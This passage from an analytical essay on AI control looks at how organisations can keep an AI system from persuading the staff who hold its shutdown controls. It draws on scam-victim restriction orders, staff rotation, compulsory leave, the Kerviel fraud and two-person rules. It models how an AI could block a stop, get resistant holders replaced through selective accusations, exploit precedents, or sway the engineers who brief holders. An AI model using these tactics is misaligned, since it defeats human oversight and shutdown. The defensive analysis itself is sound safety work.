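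How well each of these works is unclear. Sun told parliament that the police did not track how many of their interventions with potential victims succeeded or failed. In the first half of 2026, interventions by the police and their partners prevented at least S$127.1 million in potential losses, while victims lost about S$410.6 million. The S$127.1 million figure must rest on estimates of what people would otherwise have sent. It also combines many measures, so we can't tell from it whether phone calls, delays or relatives prevented most of the losses.

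The evidence behind an alert is the closest equivalent shutdown controls have to a payment trail. A colleague who receives the same logs directly from the monitor, without the AI's commentary, can judge whether the control holder's decision fits them. The colleague doesn't need to work out what the holder is thinking, just as a bank can recognise a scammer's account without knowing why the customer trusts its owner.

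### Singapore's restriction orders

Scam victims who cannot be convinced that they are being scammed are a large enough problem that Singapore passed a law about them. In the first nine months of 2024, victims made the transfer themselves in 86% of reported scams, and those cases accounted for 94% of losses. Neither the police nor the banks had the legal power to stop these victims from sending money. The Protection from Scams Act 2025, which took effect on 1 July 2025, gives the police that power.

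A restriction order tells banks to block a person's transfers, cash withdrawals and borrowing. According to *Protection from Scams Act in Force from 1 July 2025*, a summary by the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, the police must reasonably believe that the person will give money to a scammer or borrow to do so, and the order must be necessary for the person's protection. An order is a last resort, after other attempts to convince the person have failed. In deciding, the police consider whether the person is still in contact with the scammer, has already sent money and still believes the scammer's story.

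The purpose is to gain time. While the order is in force, the police can gather more evidence, bring in relatives and refer the victim to a counsellor. Several safeguards limit the power:

- An order lasts at most 30 days. The police can extend it five times, to a maximum of 180 days, and must then let it lapse even if the victim still intends to pay.
- The person can apply for money for living costs, medical bills and similar needs.
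- Only the director of the police's Commercial Affairs Department, or a deputy in the director's absence, can approve an order.
- The person can appeal to the Commissioner of Police, whose decision is final. The order stays in force during the appeal.

About 90% of respondents to a public consultation supported the proposals, while a minority objected that they intruded on personal autonomy. One member of parliament suggested letting people opt out in advance. Sun replied that the time limit already balanced protection with autonomy, and that responsibility would lie with the individual after it expired.

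The police have used the power much less than expected. Sun forecast five to ten orders a month, but the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026) counted only 12 by 15 February 2026, fewer than two a month. Ten of the 12 people asked for money for daily expenses, and the police approved all ten requests. The low number could mean that officers are cautious, that the possibility of an order helps them convince victims, or that they find cases too late. The ministry's figures don't distinguish between these explanations.

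By 15 February, three of the 12 orders had ended. The police lifted one because they judged that the person was no longer at risk, and the other two ran to the 180-day limit. Those two must have begun by 19 August, and Fintech News Singapore reported that the police had issued only two orders by 21 August, so these were the first two issued. Two cases prove little, but they suggest that some victims stay convinced for a long time even when the fraudster can no longer get money from them.

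### Transferring a holder's authority for a while

The equivalent for shutdown controls would be a temporary transfer of authority. If somebody suspects that a holder has been persuaded, another person would take over the holder's decisions until the suspicion has been investigated. The table shows how Singapore's rules might be adapted. The right-hand column is a proposal that no organisation appears to have tested.

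| | Singapore's restriction order | A temporary transfer for holders |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Reasonable belief that the person will pay a scammer, after attempts to convince them have failed | A modest suspicion, such as an unexplained reversal during an alert |
| Who decides | A senior police officer | A manager whom the persuader has not reached |
| Duration | 30 days, with up to five extensions | One shift or a few days, with a fixed limit |
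| What the person keeps | Money for living costs and bills | Pay, rank, other duties and the power to order a stop |
| Appeal | To the Commissioner of Police, with the order still in force | To a second manager, with the transfer still in force |

The evidence can be weaker than in Singapore because much less is at stake for the person. An order cuts people off from their own money, whereas shutdown authority belongs to the organisation, which can reassign it for a day without wronging anyone. Let C be the cost of replacing a sound holder and L the cost of leaving a persuaded one in place. If p is the chance that the holder has been persuaded, replacement is worthwhile when

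p × L > (1 − p) × C.

For the alarm that is right about 7% of the time, this holds if L is more than about 12 times C. A 7% chance is far too low to justify discipline, but it may well justify asking a colleague to take the next shift if the alternative could be a dangerous system running unchecked. With 200 holders, replacing the ten or eleven people the test flags is an inconvenience. A company with only five holders could run out of substitutes and would need stronger evidence before replacing anyone.

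Because time is short, the transfer should also come before the conversation with the holder. Singapore's police do the reverse, trying to convince the victim first and restricting the account only if that fails. Under a 30-minute rule like OpenAI's, a long discussion could use up the time available, and the holder would mostly spend it repeating the system's case. A manager could make the transfer by reassigning a login or a pager, which takes seconds if the organisation has prepared for it.

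Singapore's ministry considered graduated restrictions that would let victims keep paying regular bills automatically, but decided not to prioritise them after the banks said this would require significant changes to their systems. A company that wants to be able to remove one power from a holder and leave another in place should therefore build that distinction into its shutdown controls from the start.

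The person who decides on the transfer needs to be someone the AI system has no contact with. A scam victim's bank and the police can usually judge the scam soundly because the scammer has talked only to the victim. An AI system, by contrast, may be in daily contact with everyone in the department, including the holder's manager. The company could name a few people in advance who do not work with the system, and send them the monitor's evidence by a route that the system cannot read or alter. They would only have to decide whether somebody else should look at the alert, not whether it was genuine. The replacement also needs to start from the raw evidence, because a summary from the holder may simply repeat the system's explanation.

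Colleagues will report doubts about a holder more readily if a transfer carries no blame and means a free afternoon for the holder, not an investigation. Holders could request a transfer themselves, and managers could order some at random, so that nobody could infer suspicion from a change of shift. Many financial firms already use compulsory leave to expose wrongdoing, and staff accept it as routine. The company should keep transfers separate from any disciplinary process and out of performance reviews. If evidence of bribery or deliberate sabotage emerges, a separate investigation can deal with it.

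The transfer must also end. *Speech by Fadli Fawzi on Scams Countermeasures and Other Matters Bill* contrasts restriction orders with an older Singaporean power to freeze accounts, which has no maximum period and no automatic review. Without a maximum period and automatic review, a temporary transfer could quietly become a demotion. But if the transfer ends automatically, the holder may still be as convinced as before, as some fraud victims are. The company could then offer a permanent move to other work, but that is a staffing decision and should rest on better evidence than a single alarm.

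### How a persuader could exploit the procedure

A persuader can also exploit a procedure that removes holders on modest evidence. If a holder keeps refusing to restart a system, accusing the holder may be easier for the system than persuading them. The system could tell a manager that the holder has seemed erratic lately, or select messages in which the holder sounds unreasonable. It need not lie, since anyone who works under pressure for months will have written something that looks bad out of context. People can misuse the procedure in the same way. A manager who wants a training run to finish on time might sincerely believe that a cautious engineer has lost perspective.

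Each removal gives the persuader a new person to try, so a persuader who can get resistant holders replaced could use this safeguard to find one who gives in. If each replacement has a 10% chance of giving in, the chance that at least one of ten does is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

INSA warns that insider-threat programs can unintentionally interfere with legitimate whistleblowing. The danger is greater for shutdown controls because a staff member who is resisting pressure can look like one who has been persuaded. Both may hold firmly to an unpopular view and distrust the people questioning them.

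If an accused holder keeps the power to order a stop, there is much less incentive to make false accusations. When one person can stop the system alone, a persuader that wants it to continue gains little by getting that person transferred, because the transfer removes only the power to dismiss alerts and approve restarts. This protection fails if the persuader wants an unnecessary shutdown. The suspected holder is then the one pressing for a stop, so the company would have to suspend that power instead and ask someone else to examine the evidence quickly.

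Other rules can make accusations harder to exploit. An accusation that rests only on the system's statements, or on records it could have edited, should not be enough to transfer a holder. The replacement should come from a list fixed in advance, so that neither the accuser nor the system can choose who takes over. The company should record which holders it transfers and what they had decided beforehand. If most of them had recently refused a restart, someone outside the department should find out who raised the suspicions and where the evidence came from.

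## Rotation, compulsory leave and limits on contact with the AI

A temporary transfer is triggered by suspicion, which a persuader can direct at a holder who refuses to give in. An organisation can also interrupt contact between holders and an AI system on a schedule, without waiting for suspicion. Rotation moves a holder to other work after a fixed time, and compulsory leave takes the holder away for a week or two. Limits on contact leave the holder in post but restrict how the system can communicate with them. Banks and governments have long used rotation and leave against fraud and corruption, so there is some evidence on both, but it mostly concerns people who knew they were hiding something.

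Rotation ends a relationship, along with any trust, habits and favours that have built up in it. It also exposes past decisions to a successor, who has no reason to defend them. These effects are easy to confuse, but an organisation can have either one alone. Rotation only ends the relationship if nobody opens the old files, and an audit can review those files without replacing the holder.

### Bribery between strangers

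In 1998 the German government issued a directive on rotating officials in posts exposed to corruption. *Staff Rotation* (Abbink, 1999; journal version 2004) tested rotation with a game played mostly by students in Bonn. In each of 30 rounds, one player acted as a firm and another as a public official, though the instructions never mentioned bribery. The firm could send the official up to nine talers, an invented currency, and an official who accepted received three times the amount sent.

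The official then chose between an honest option, which gave both players 36 talers, and a corrupt one, which gave the firm 56 and the official 30 but took three talers from each of the 16 other people in the session. Accepting a payment carried a 0.3% risk that both players would lose all their earnings. An official who cared only about the current round would keep the payment and choose the honest option, so the corrupt one appealed mainly to officials who felt obliged to return the favour or hoped for more payments later.

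Abbink compared 18 pairs from an earlier experiment, who had stayed together throughout, with 54 people who got a new, anonymous partner each round. With changing partners, the average payment was 1.65 talers instead of 2.93, and officials chose the corrupt option in 14.3% of rounds instead of 43.3%.

Later experiments also found that rotation changes how officials behave, but its effect on the people offering bribes is less consistent. *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) found that rotation did not change the share of firms offering bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer harmful decisions. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, players acting as officials in both countries were less likely to return a favour from a stranger. The German players acting as firms anticipated this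 and offered bribes less often.

These experiments are useful evidence about favours. If an AI system offers to finish an engineer's overdue project, the engineer has less reason to repay it when a colleague will soon take over. The experiments are poor evidence about deception, because a deceived holder isn't repaying anything. Abbink's players also couldn't tell whom they were facing, so a firm could not keep notes on an official or build on earlier exchanges, whereas an AI system will often know whom it is talking to.

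### Loan officers who expected a successor

The best field evidence on review by a successor comes from a multinational bank's lending to small and medium-sized firms in Argentina. *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008 working paper, published in a journal in 2010) covers 100 loan officers and 1,248 borrowers. Each officer recommended how much to lend to a firm and rated its risk each month from 1 (safest) to 5. Officers had a reason to hide bad news because a failing borrower reflected badly on whoever had recommended the loan. The bank's policy was to reassign a borrower to a different officer after about three years.

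The researchers compared these ratings with the ratings other banks gave the same firms. During an officer's first two years with a borrower, the officer's ratings became more optimistic than other banks' ratings and worse at predicting default. Both trends reversed in the third year, when the officer was likely to be replaced. After adjustment for other banks' ratings, firms rated 2 were no more likely to default than firms rated 1 at the end of the second year, but 28 percentage points more likely at the end of the third.

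The prospect of a successor seems to have been enough to cause this, because the ratings also improved for borrowers who kept the same officer in the third year. A risk score that a computer calculated from the borrowers' accounts showed no such pattern. Officers had good reason to report problems before a successor could. Those who downgraded a borrower in the third year went on to manage about 15% fewer firms, but the damage to an officer's career was two to four times as large if the successor exposed the problem. Successors who reported bad news within six months weren't penalized. Rotation had no effect on the reporting of the oldest quarter of officers, who presumably had established reputations.

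A holder who has dismissed an alert is in a similar position, because reopening the case means admitting a possible mistake. Knowing that a successor will read the file could encourage the holder to reopen doubtful cases and record better reasons. But the loan officers knew they were hiding bad news, while a holder the AI has persuaded believes the decision was right, so the successor has to find the mistake without the holder's help.

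The successor needs verifiable records to review. Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020), in *Costs of Job Rotation*, distinguish hard information, which others can verify, from soft information, such as a loan officer's impression of a borrower's honesty. Rotation disciplines both the old officer and the new one when managers have hard information, because they can tell which of the two is to blame for a bad loan. When the information is soft, each officer can do less work and blame the other. Their loan data support this concern.

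Shutdown decisions could easily rest on soft information, such as a judgment that "the system's explanation seemed convincing", which a successor cannot check. Banks also eventually learn which borrowers default, whereas a wrongly dismissed alert may never have a visible consequence.

### Two weeks away from the desk

American bank supervisors have recommended compulsory absence for decades. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (1996, last revised October 2025) recommends that staff in posts such as trading and wire transfer be away for at least two consecutive weeks. The reasoning is that most internal frauds stay hidden only if the offender is constantly present.

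The conditions of the leave matter more than the time off itself. The absence should last long enough for all pending transactions to clear. The bank must cut off the employee's remote access and forbid colleagues to carry out the employee's instructions. Most importantly, someone else must do the employee's daily work, because doing that work reveals unusual activity. Managers must document any exceptions and report them to the internal auditors.

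*Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 fraud cases. Its publisher, a professional body called the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), collected them from the investigators who worked on them. In 27% of the cases, the victim organisation had job rotation or compulsory leave. The median loss was $65,000 in those organisations and $128,000 in the others, and the typical fraud lasted eight months instead of twelve.

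These are correlations, and rotation and leave probably don't explain the whole difference. Organisations that have them also differ in other ways. Only 8% of the victims with fewer than 100 employees used either, compared with 32% of larger ones, and the larger organisations were also much more likely to have each of the other controls in the survey. All 18 controls were associated with lower losses. A written code of conduct was associated with a 50% reduction, about the same as rotation and leave, but a document alone is unlikely to halve losses.

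The survey also covers only discovered frauds. If compulsory leave exposes small frauds that would otherwise stay hidden, the median loss falls even if no fraud becomes smaller. Exposing them would still be useful, but the figures suggest a different benefit, that leave reduces the losses from fraud. ACFE describes controls as "associated with" lower losses. Surprise audits, which leave everybody in post, had almost the same association with losses as rotation and leave, and a stronger one with how long frauds lasted. This is consistent with the idea that having someone new examine the work matters more than replacing the person who does it.

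Leave has a narrower use against persuasion than against fraud. It could expose a holder who keeps dismissing the same alert, since the stand-in would have to judge that alert too. It does much less about a single approval to restart a system, which stands without further action from the holder. An organisation also can't count on two weeks away to undo the persuasion, since Hackenburg and colleagues measured its fading over months.

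### How Jérôme Kerviel avoided taking leave

Leave rules work only if someone enforces them. Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at the French bank Société Générale, hid enormous bets on stock indices behind fictitious trades, and the bank lost €4.9 billion when it discovered and unwound the bets in January 2008. The bank's internal inquiry, *Mission Green* (2008), counted 947 fictitious trades of the main type he used. Kerviel had to cancel each one before anybody asked the supposed counterparty to confirm it, then enter a replacement. A colleague covering his work for two weeks, without taking instructions from him, would have had a good chance of noticing.

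Kerviel's managers knew that he avoided holidays. One raised the matter formally four times in 2006 and 2007, without effect, and accepted Kerviel's explanation, which repeatedly referred to his father's death. According to a news report quoted in Naked Capitalism's *The Real Failure of Controls at Societe Generale* (2008), he took only four days off in August 2007 and postponed a holiday at the end of the year. He closed a hidden position of €28 billion that same August. Employees who set their own leave dates can arrange to be away when there is little to find.

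A change of supervisor helped Kerviel. His direct manager resigned in January 2007, and the bank did not fill the post until April. In March, Kerviel himself signed off the earnings of his main trading account, and by the end of the month he had a hidden futures position of €5.5 billion. The new manager had no specific knowledge of trading, did not examine positions in detail, and told the inquiry that he trusted the traders to answer questions. Rotating the holders of shutdown controls can create the same weakness if an experienced holder leaves before the replacement is ready.

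The bank ran the inquiry itself and had an interest in its findings. Mediapart reported that Kerviel insisted his superiors knew what he was doing, which they denied. The inquiry also treats his missed holidays as a lesser warning than his implausible earnings and cash flows, so the case does not prove that enforcing leave would have prevented the loss. Other banks were lax too. The Independent reported at the time that Britain's financial regulator was worried about London banks that didn't make their traders take two consecutive weeks off.

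An organisation that adopts compulsory leave for holders should have someone outside the team set the dates, and should not let line managers waive the leave out of sympathy. The AI system shouldn't draw up the rota either. Two weeks' leave for each of 20 holders would require 40 weeks of cover a year, which is less than one extra post, and most of it would coincide with holidays that people take anyway.

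### Rotation against an AI persuader

When an official leaves a post, a human briber has to start again with a stranger, but an AI system may interact with every successor who holds the shutdown controls, so it can keep much of what it gained from the previous holder.

| What the persuader has gained | Does a new holder remove it? |
|---|---|
| The old holder's trust and habit of accepting explanations | Yes, although the newcomer may already trust the system from other work |
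| Small concessions | Partly, because the system can cite them as precedents |
| Knowledge of the old holder's weak points | Yes, until that person returns |
| Knowledge of which arguments work on holders in general | No, unless the operator clears the system's memory and keeps the conversations out of its training |
| Influence over the records that holders consult | No |

Precedents are an underrated problem when holders rotate. The AI could tell a new holder, perhaps truthfully, that the previous holder cleared 30 similar alerts. If the AI had persuaded the previous holder to clear them, the new holder would inherit the results of that persuasion as established practice.

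New holders also know less and ask more questions. If the quickest way to learn what happened last month is to ask the AI, its account becomes the starting point for everything they learn afterwards. Holders who each get the same briefing can end up with the same wrong belief, and that shared error can defeat any safeguard that relies on their separate judgment.

Whether rotation helps depends on when the people who hold the shutdown controls are most vulnerable to persuasion, which nobody has measured. If a new holder has a 5% chance of giving in during the first month and a 1% chance in each later month, the chance that someone gives in within two years is about 25% with a single holder and about 44% with a new holder every three months. If the monthly risk instead starts at 1% and rises by half a percentage point each month as trust builds, the two-year risk is about 82% with a single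 holder, and rotation every three months reduces it to about 30%.

The second calculation assumes that the risk falls back to 1% with each new person. That is reasonable if the risk grows because the holder becomes more trusting. If it grows because the system gets better at persuading people, changing the holder does little to reduce it, and the operator would have to reset the system too. Clearing the system's memory between holders is simple in principle, but it may delete information that the system needs for its work.

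Rotation sacrifices expertise even when there is no persuader. Holders take months to learn what normal activity looks like, and a newcomer may dismiss a real alert or stop a harmless run. Hertzberg and colleagues could measure only the effect of a three-year rule, so their study doesn't show how often to rotate. When AI systems change fast, a holder's knowledge goes out of date sooner, so moving people sacrifices less, but everyone is often something of a beginner.

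Officers at the Argentine bank each managed several firms and handed them over on different dates, so nobody started with an entirely unfamiliar portfolio. A company could similarly stagger its holders' rotations so that most of the team always knows the system well.

Rotation is most useful when the successor reviews old decisions from records that the AI did not write. Before reading the predecessor's notes or talking to the system, the new holder could decide past alerts afresh from the original logs. Someone else would then compare the two sets of decisions and look into the differences. This works even if the predecessor acted in good faith, because it doesn't rely on them to report a problem. It also gives the new holder practice on real cases.

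The review has to be thorough. Suppose the old holder dismissed 40 alerts, two of them wrongly, and the successor recognises a wrong dismissal half the time. Reviewing all 40 gives a 75% chance of finding at least one mistake, but reviewing a random sample of ten gives only a 24% chance. If there are too many to review, those dismissed after a long exchange with the system are the obvious place to start.

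### Restricting what the system can say to holders

*Thinking Inside the Box* by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) is an early detailed discussion of limiting contact with an AI. They considered an "oracle", an AI system that acts on the world only by answering questions. They concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted system but could still be dangerous, partly because its answers can influence the people who read them.

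Companies have since given AI systems far more freedom than an oracle would have, and few would now limit a commercial system to answering questions. But an operator can still practically let the system work normally with most staff and restrict only what it can communicate to holders of the shutdown controls, especially during an alert.

The strictest limit is to ban conversation between the holder and the AI. The holder receives the alert and the original logs but can't question the system. The system then can't adapt its arguments to the holder's replies, flatter the holder or keep asking for more time. It also can't point out an innocent explanation that the holder has missed, so this limit will cause some unnecessary shutdowns.

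A less strict option is to limit the system to short messages in a fixed format, which might be a form with five questions and four possible answers to each. Such a form allows only 1,024 messages, few enough for people to examine all of them in advance and remove any that put pressure on the reader. The system can still lie by choosing the wrong answer, but it can't add a moving appeal. Designers should leave out any box for "other comments", since that would bring back free text.

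Limiting the speed and length of the AI's replies interferes least with normal work, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that an AI held to human speed and length was still very persuasive. Conversations with it also lasted about as many turns as those with the unrestricted AI (6.4 and 6.5), so an operator who wants fewer exchanges has to cap them separately. The restricted AI sent one reply of about 51 words every 92 seconds. At that pace, a system could send at most 19 replies in half an hour, or roughly 1,000 words, which is still enough for a good argument. Slow replies also help an AI that only needs to delay shutdown, if it keeps running in the meantime.

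### Checking claims through a separate channel

To find out whether a message is true, a holder needs a source that the system can't influence, and limits on messages don't provide one. For a claim about a scheduled backup, the source could be a protected record or the person who runs the backups.

Société Générale had several chances to make such checks, and the inquiry shows how they can fail. Kerviel forged seven emails to support his answers when staff questioned his trades. In July 2007, the bank's middle office, which checks and records trades, asked his trading assistant about a discrepancy. The assistant belonged to a division independent of the traders, so his answer looked like separate confirmation, but he had asked Kerviel and passed on the explanation unchanged. Kerviel also varied his fictitious trades, so he seldom had to deal with the same people twice.

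Even after a warning from outside the bank, staff relied on the trader's own explanation. In November 2007, the derivatives exchange Eurex wrote to ask about Kerviel's activity, including purchases worth nearly €1.2 billion within two hours. The department handling the letter sent Kerviel's explanations to his manager to verify, but the manager did not react. The fraud came to light in January through checks on how much capital the bank needed to cover the risk that its trading partners would not pay. Those checks used the trades for a different purpose, and Kerviel's usual excuses no longer fitted.

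Holders should therefore be able to trace each confirmation from a separate channel back to a record or a person that the AI could not have influenced. Asking a colleague is not an independent check if the colleague gets the answer from the AI, and neither is using a second AI system that reads the first one's summary. The company has to set up these channels before an alert, because nobody will have time to do it during one.

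A true answer may still mislead. The backup may have happened as the system described, while another connection two minutes later carried other data. Holders therefore need to search the logs themselves as well as check the system's claims. They also need a limit on the number of claims, because checking dozens could take the whole half hour even if all of them were true. An operator could allow three claims per alert, each with a reference to a protected record, and tell holders to give no weight to anything they can't check, including the system's description of its own intentions.

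### When isolated holders depend on other people

A holder of the shutdown controls who never talks to the AI system still needs someone to explain what it does. Engineers who work with it every day will write the briefings, interpret unusual logs and answer the holder's questions. The system can try to persuade these engineers instead, and their sincere, expert support may convince the holder more than anything the system could say. The Federal Reserve's guidance addresses a similar problem by forbidding colleagues to carry out an absent employee's instructions. Forbidding engineers to pass on the system's arguments is harder, because they may have adopted the arguments as their own.

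Isolating the holder of a shutdown control from the AI adds little protection unless the holder is able and willing to disagree with the engineers who brief them. Suppose the AI has a 10% chance of persuading anyone it talks to. If it talks only to an engineer who briefs the holder, and the holder accepts nine out of ten mistaken briefings, the chance of a wrong decision is 9%, compared with 10% if the AI talked to the holder directly. If the holder also studies the original logs and accepts only four out of ten, the chance falls to 4%.

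That takes knowledge, which holders gradually lose when they are isolated from the system. A holder who hasn't used it for a year may not recognise what is odd about a log, and may defer to the engineers as Kerviel's new manager deferred to his traders. A holder who feels unqualified to judge could also order a stop at every alert. That would defeat a persuader who wants the system to run, but it would be expensive, and managers would soon look for somebody less cautious.

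Combining rotation with isolation could reduce this problem. Engineers could work with the system for some months, then hold the shutdown controls for a few more without any contact with it. They would have recent knowledge of the system, and it could no longer respond to what they said or did. They would also keep any trust they had formed in it, so their first task could be to review old alerts using the original logs, where they might find out whether the system had deserved that trust. No organisation appears to have tried this arrangement, and it needs enough qualified people to fill both roles.

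A small company may not have enough staff to assign the shutdown controls to people who don't work with the AI every day. It can still keep the AI out of the conversation during an alert and give the holder direct access to the logs. Holders who work with the AI daily could still be persuaded gradually, but it couldn't argue against a shutdown during the half hour in which they have to decide.

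## Requiring more than one person to decide

Rotation and limits on contact still leave one holder who can make the wrong decision alone. An organisation can instead have several people share the decision, so that a persuader has to win over more than one of them. Whether this helps depends on which decision they share, because a rule that makes a dangerous system hard to restart can also make it hard to stop if the organisation applies it to both.

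### Rules designed to prevent acts

Separation of duties, an old practice in accounting, divides a task so that no one person can complete it alone. For example, one clerk approves an invoice, another pays it, and a third compares the payments with the bank statement, so a thief needs accomplices. Anti-corruption bodies recommend a simple version, the four-eyes principle, which requires at least two people to conduct a piece of business together. Schikora (*Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, 2011) calls it one of their most prominent recommendations, along with staff rotation, but found no theory or field evidence to support it.

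The two-person rule requires two authorised people to be present for a critical task, so that each can see what the other is doing. Armed forces use it routinely when handling nuclear weapons, and Russia's nuclear weapons guards have a three-man rule, according to Bunn's *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004).

A quorum is the number of holders who must agree before an action takes effect. Cryptography can enforce one. In 1979 Adi Shamir showed how to split a secret key into n parts so that any k of them restore it, while k − 1 parts reveal nothing about it. If a command needs that key and each holder has one part, persuading fewer than k holders is not enough to get the command issued.

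All these rules make it harder to do something, such as pay an invoice or arm a weapon. That suits organisations that mainly fear an unauthorised act, but nuclear forces must also be able to act when needed. *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes a book by the political scientist Scott Sagan, which describes the demand that these forces always be effective, even after a surprise attack, and never permit unauthorised use. Requiring another person's consent helps prevent unauthorised use but makes it harder to ensure that the forces can always respond.

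A persuader who wants an AI system to keep running usually wants the people who hold its shutdown controls to do nothing. If two people must agree to stop the system, the persuader has to win over only one of them. A company that applied the two-person rule for nuclear weapons to its stop button would therefore help the persuader. The rule is useful for actions the persuader wants people to take, such as restarting a stopped system, raising a monitor's alert threshold, or dismissing an alert as false.

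### How many holders a persuader must win over

Suppose that k of n holders must agree to stop a system. A persuader who wants to block a justified stop must leave fewer than k holders willing to order it, which means winning over

n − k + 1

of them. A persuader who wants to force an unwarranted stop must win over k. Lowering k makes blocking harder and forcing easier by the same number of people.

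The table gives the chances for three holders, assuming a persuader has a 0.2 chance of winning over each one and the outcomes are independent.

| Who must agree to stop | Holders needed to block a stop | Chance of blocking it | Holders needed to force a stop | Chance of forcing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 3 | 0.008 | 1 | 0.488 |
| Any two | 2 | 0.104 | 2 | 0.104 |
| All three | 1 | 0.488 | 3 | 0.008 |

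With a single holder, both chances would be 0.2. Requiring all three holders to agree more than doubles the chance that a persuader can block a stop, while letting any one of them order a stop reduces it to a twenty-fifth of the single-holder chance.

A high quorum for restarts makes an unwarranted restart less likely. If all three holders must agree, an unwarranted restart requires all three to be persuaded, which again has a probability of 0.008. But one persuaded holder could then keep a safe system switched off. A company that fears this, perhaps because a rival system is doing the persuading, could let any two holders approve a restart and accept a 0.104 probability of an unwarranted restart and the same probability that a safe system is kept off.

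All these rules give weaker protection against a persuader that keeps trying. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and holders stay persuaded once they have given in. After ten attempts on each of three holders, the chance of having persuaded any particular one is about 10%, and the chance of having persuaded all three is less than 0.1%. After a hundred attempts on each, those chances rise to about 63% and 25%.

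### When one argument persuades everyone

A common-cause failure occurs when one cause defeats several safeguards at once. For example, three holders who see the same falsified log or hear the same persuasive argument can all reach the same wrong conclusion, even if they never speak to each other.

Suppose that with probability 0.1 the persuader finds an argument that sways everyone. To keep each person's overall risk at 0.2, the chance of persuading a holder in the remaining cases has to be q, where

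0.1 + 0.9q = 0.2, so q = 1/9.

If any one holder may stop the system, the chance that a persuader can block a stop is then

0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ ≈ 0.101.

The chance that all three holders are persuaded is 0.101 with the common cause and 0.008 without it, so it makes the risk more than 12 times as high, even though no individual is easier to persuade. Adding two more holders lowers the chance only to 0.100, because the argument that sways everyone sways them too.

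The other two rules change less. When two must agree to stop, the chance of blocking rises from 0.104 to about 0.131. When all three must agree, it falls from 0.488 to about 0.368, because holders now give in together more often. Letting any one holder stop the system still protects best against blocking, but its advantage is much smaller than in the first table.

Some of the phishing emails that Ho and colleagues sent fooled far more people than others, which gives some idea of how a shared cause arises. Suppose half of all messages fool 2% of people and half fool 30%, roughly the extremes in that study. If a message is picked at random for each of two colleagues, both are fooled about 2.6% of the time. If one message is picked at random and sent to both, the figure is about 4.5%. The second case is closer to what a persuader would do, because once it has found its best argument it will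 use it on everybody.

### Two officials and one bribe

Real holders also talk to each other. Schikora tested a rule that two people must agree, using a version of the bribery game Abbink had used to test rotation. The 192 participants in Munich played ten rounds with the same partners. In this version, the corrupt favour was worth 16 units of money to the briber and cost the official 4 and the public 24.

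In some groups one official decided alone, and in others two decided jointly. The pair first chose separately. If they disagreed, they learned of each other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for one minute. The honest option took effect unless both ended up supporting the corrupt one.

Single officials completed corrupt deals in 25% of cases. Pairs did so in 47% of cases when each official received the full bribe, and in 42% when they had to split it. If two officials had each decided alone, both would have chosen corruption in at most 25% of cases, and in about 6% if their choices had been unrelated.

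The increase came mostly from pairs of officials who disagreed at first. When each official received the full bribe, both favoured the corrupt option from the start in about 24% of cases, almost the same share as for single officials. They disagreed at first in another 32%, and 73% of those disagreements ended in a corrupt deal. When they split the bribe, 53% of disagreements ended that way. So in most disagreements, the official who had first chosen honestly gave up a veto that would have blocked the deal.

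Of 132 statements in their messages, 56% argued for a strategy that would earn the pair more, and 12% mentioned the harm to others. When someone raised the harm, an argument about earnings followed in more than three quarters of cases, and 82% of those conversations ended in a corrupt deal.

A holder who may stop a system alone has the same kind of veto over letting it continue. The chance that nobody stops the system is 0.008 only if holders who are not persuaded by the AI also stand firm against their colleagues. If the AI persuades two holders, they may then persuade the third. Suppose the third gives in half the time. With independent risks of 0.2, the chance that the AI persuades exactly two holders is 0.096, so the chance that nobody stops the system rises to 0.008 + 0.096 × 0.5, or 0.056, which is seven times as high.

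The experiment used only 28 pairs of officials, and both members of each pair stood to gain from corruption. Holders don't normally earn money by dismissing an alert, though they may share an interest in finishing a training run on time. Other experiments are less discouraging. In *Do two bribe less than one?*, Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019) put two people on the briber's side of the game. This had no effect when people played once, but led to fewer bribes when they played repeatedly.

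In a student seminar paper, *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, Horten (2018) counts two earlier experiments in which the four-eyes principle increased corruption and one in which it reduced it. In Horten's own experiment, letting two officials communicate made no significant difference to their behaviour, so discussion may not be the main reason the principle can increase corruption. In Schikora's game, officials could see that their partner disagreed, and change their choice, before anyone wrote a message.

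Three or four laboratory experiments give good reason to reject the assumption that two people who know each other's views decide independently. They can't settle whether two people are generally more corrupt than one.

### Groups that lie together

A larger body of research studies groups that can earn money by lying. *Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) combined data from 123 experimental treatments, with 10,923 participants in total. In a typical task, two people each roll a die in private and earn money only if they report the same number. The average result was about 36% on a scale where 0% means honest reports and 100% means that the group lied as profitably as it could.

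Groups that made one joint decision averaged 45%, compared with 25% for groups whose members decided separately and at the same time. The difference was not significant once the researchers allowed for other features of the studies, so it is weak evidence for separate votes. Groups of three lied about as much as groups of two. In repeated tasks, people lied more when their partners did, and lying increased as the game went on.

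One of the included studies first sorted people into rule followers and rule violators. Pairs of rule followers scored about 16%, and pairs of rule violators about 41%. This suggests that the choice of second person may matter more than adding a third.

People lied less when lying would harm a third party. This is mildly reassuring about holders, since a wrong shutdown decision mostly harms others. But the effect did not appear in groups that decided jointly, which are the groups most like a committee of holders.

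The results behind these averages vary widely. The most common task produced a score of 33% and the second most common 9%. Joe, Leif and Uri (2023), in *Meaningless Means #3*, argue that averaging studies of dishonesty is often meaningless because the studies differ so much. They were criticising another meta-analysis, but the objection applies here too. Leib and colleagues also had no comparison group of people acting alone, and rely on earlier experiments for the claim that people lie more together.

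Both lines of research apply much better to bribery than to deception, because every participant who lied knew they were lying. If an AI system offers two engineers something they both want, such as a finished project, these results suggest that neither will reliably restrain the other. They provide little evidence about how two engineers would act if both believed a false explanation.

### Whether a second person still pays attention

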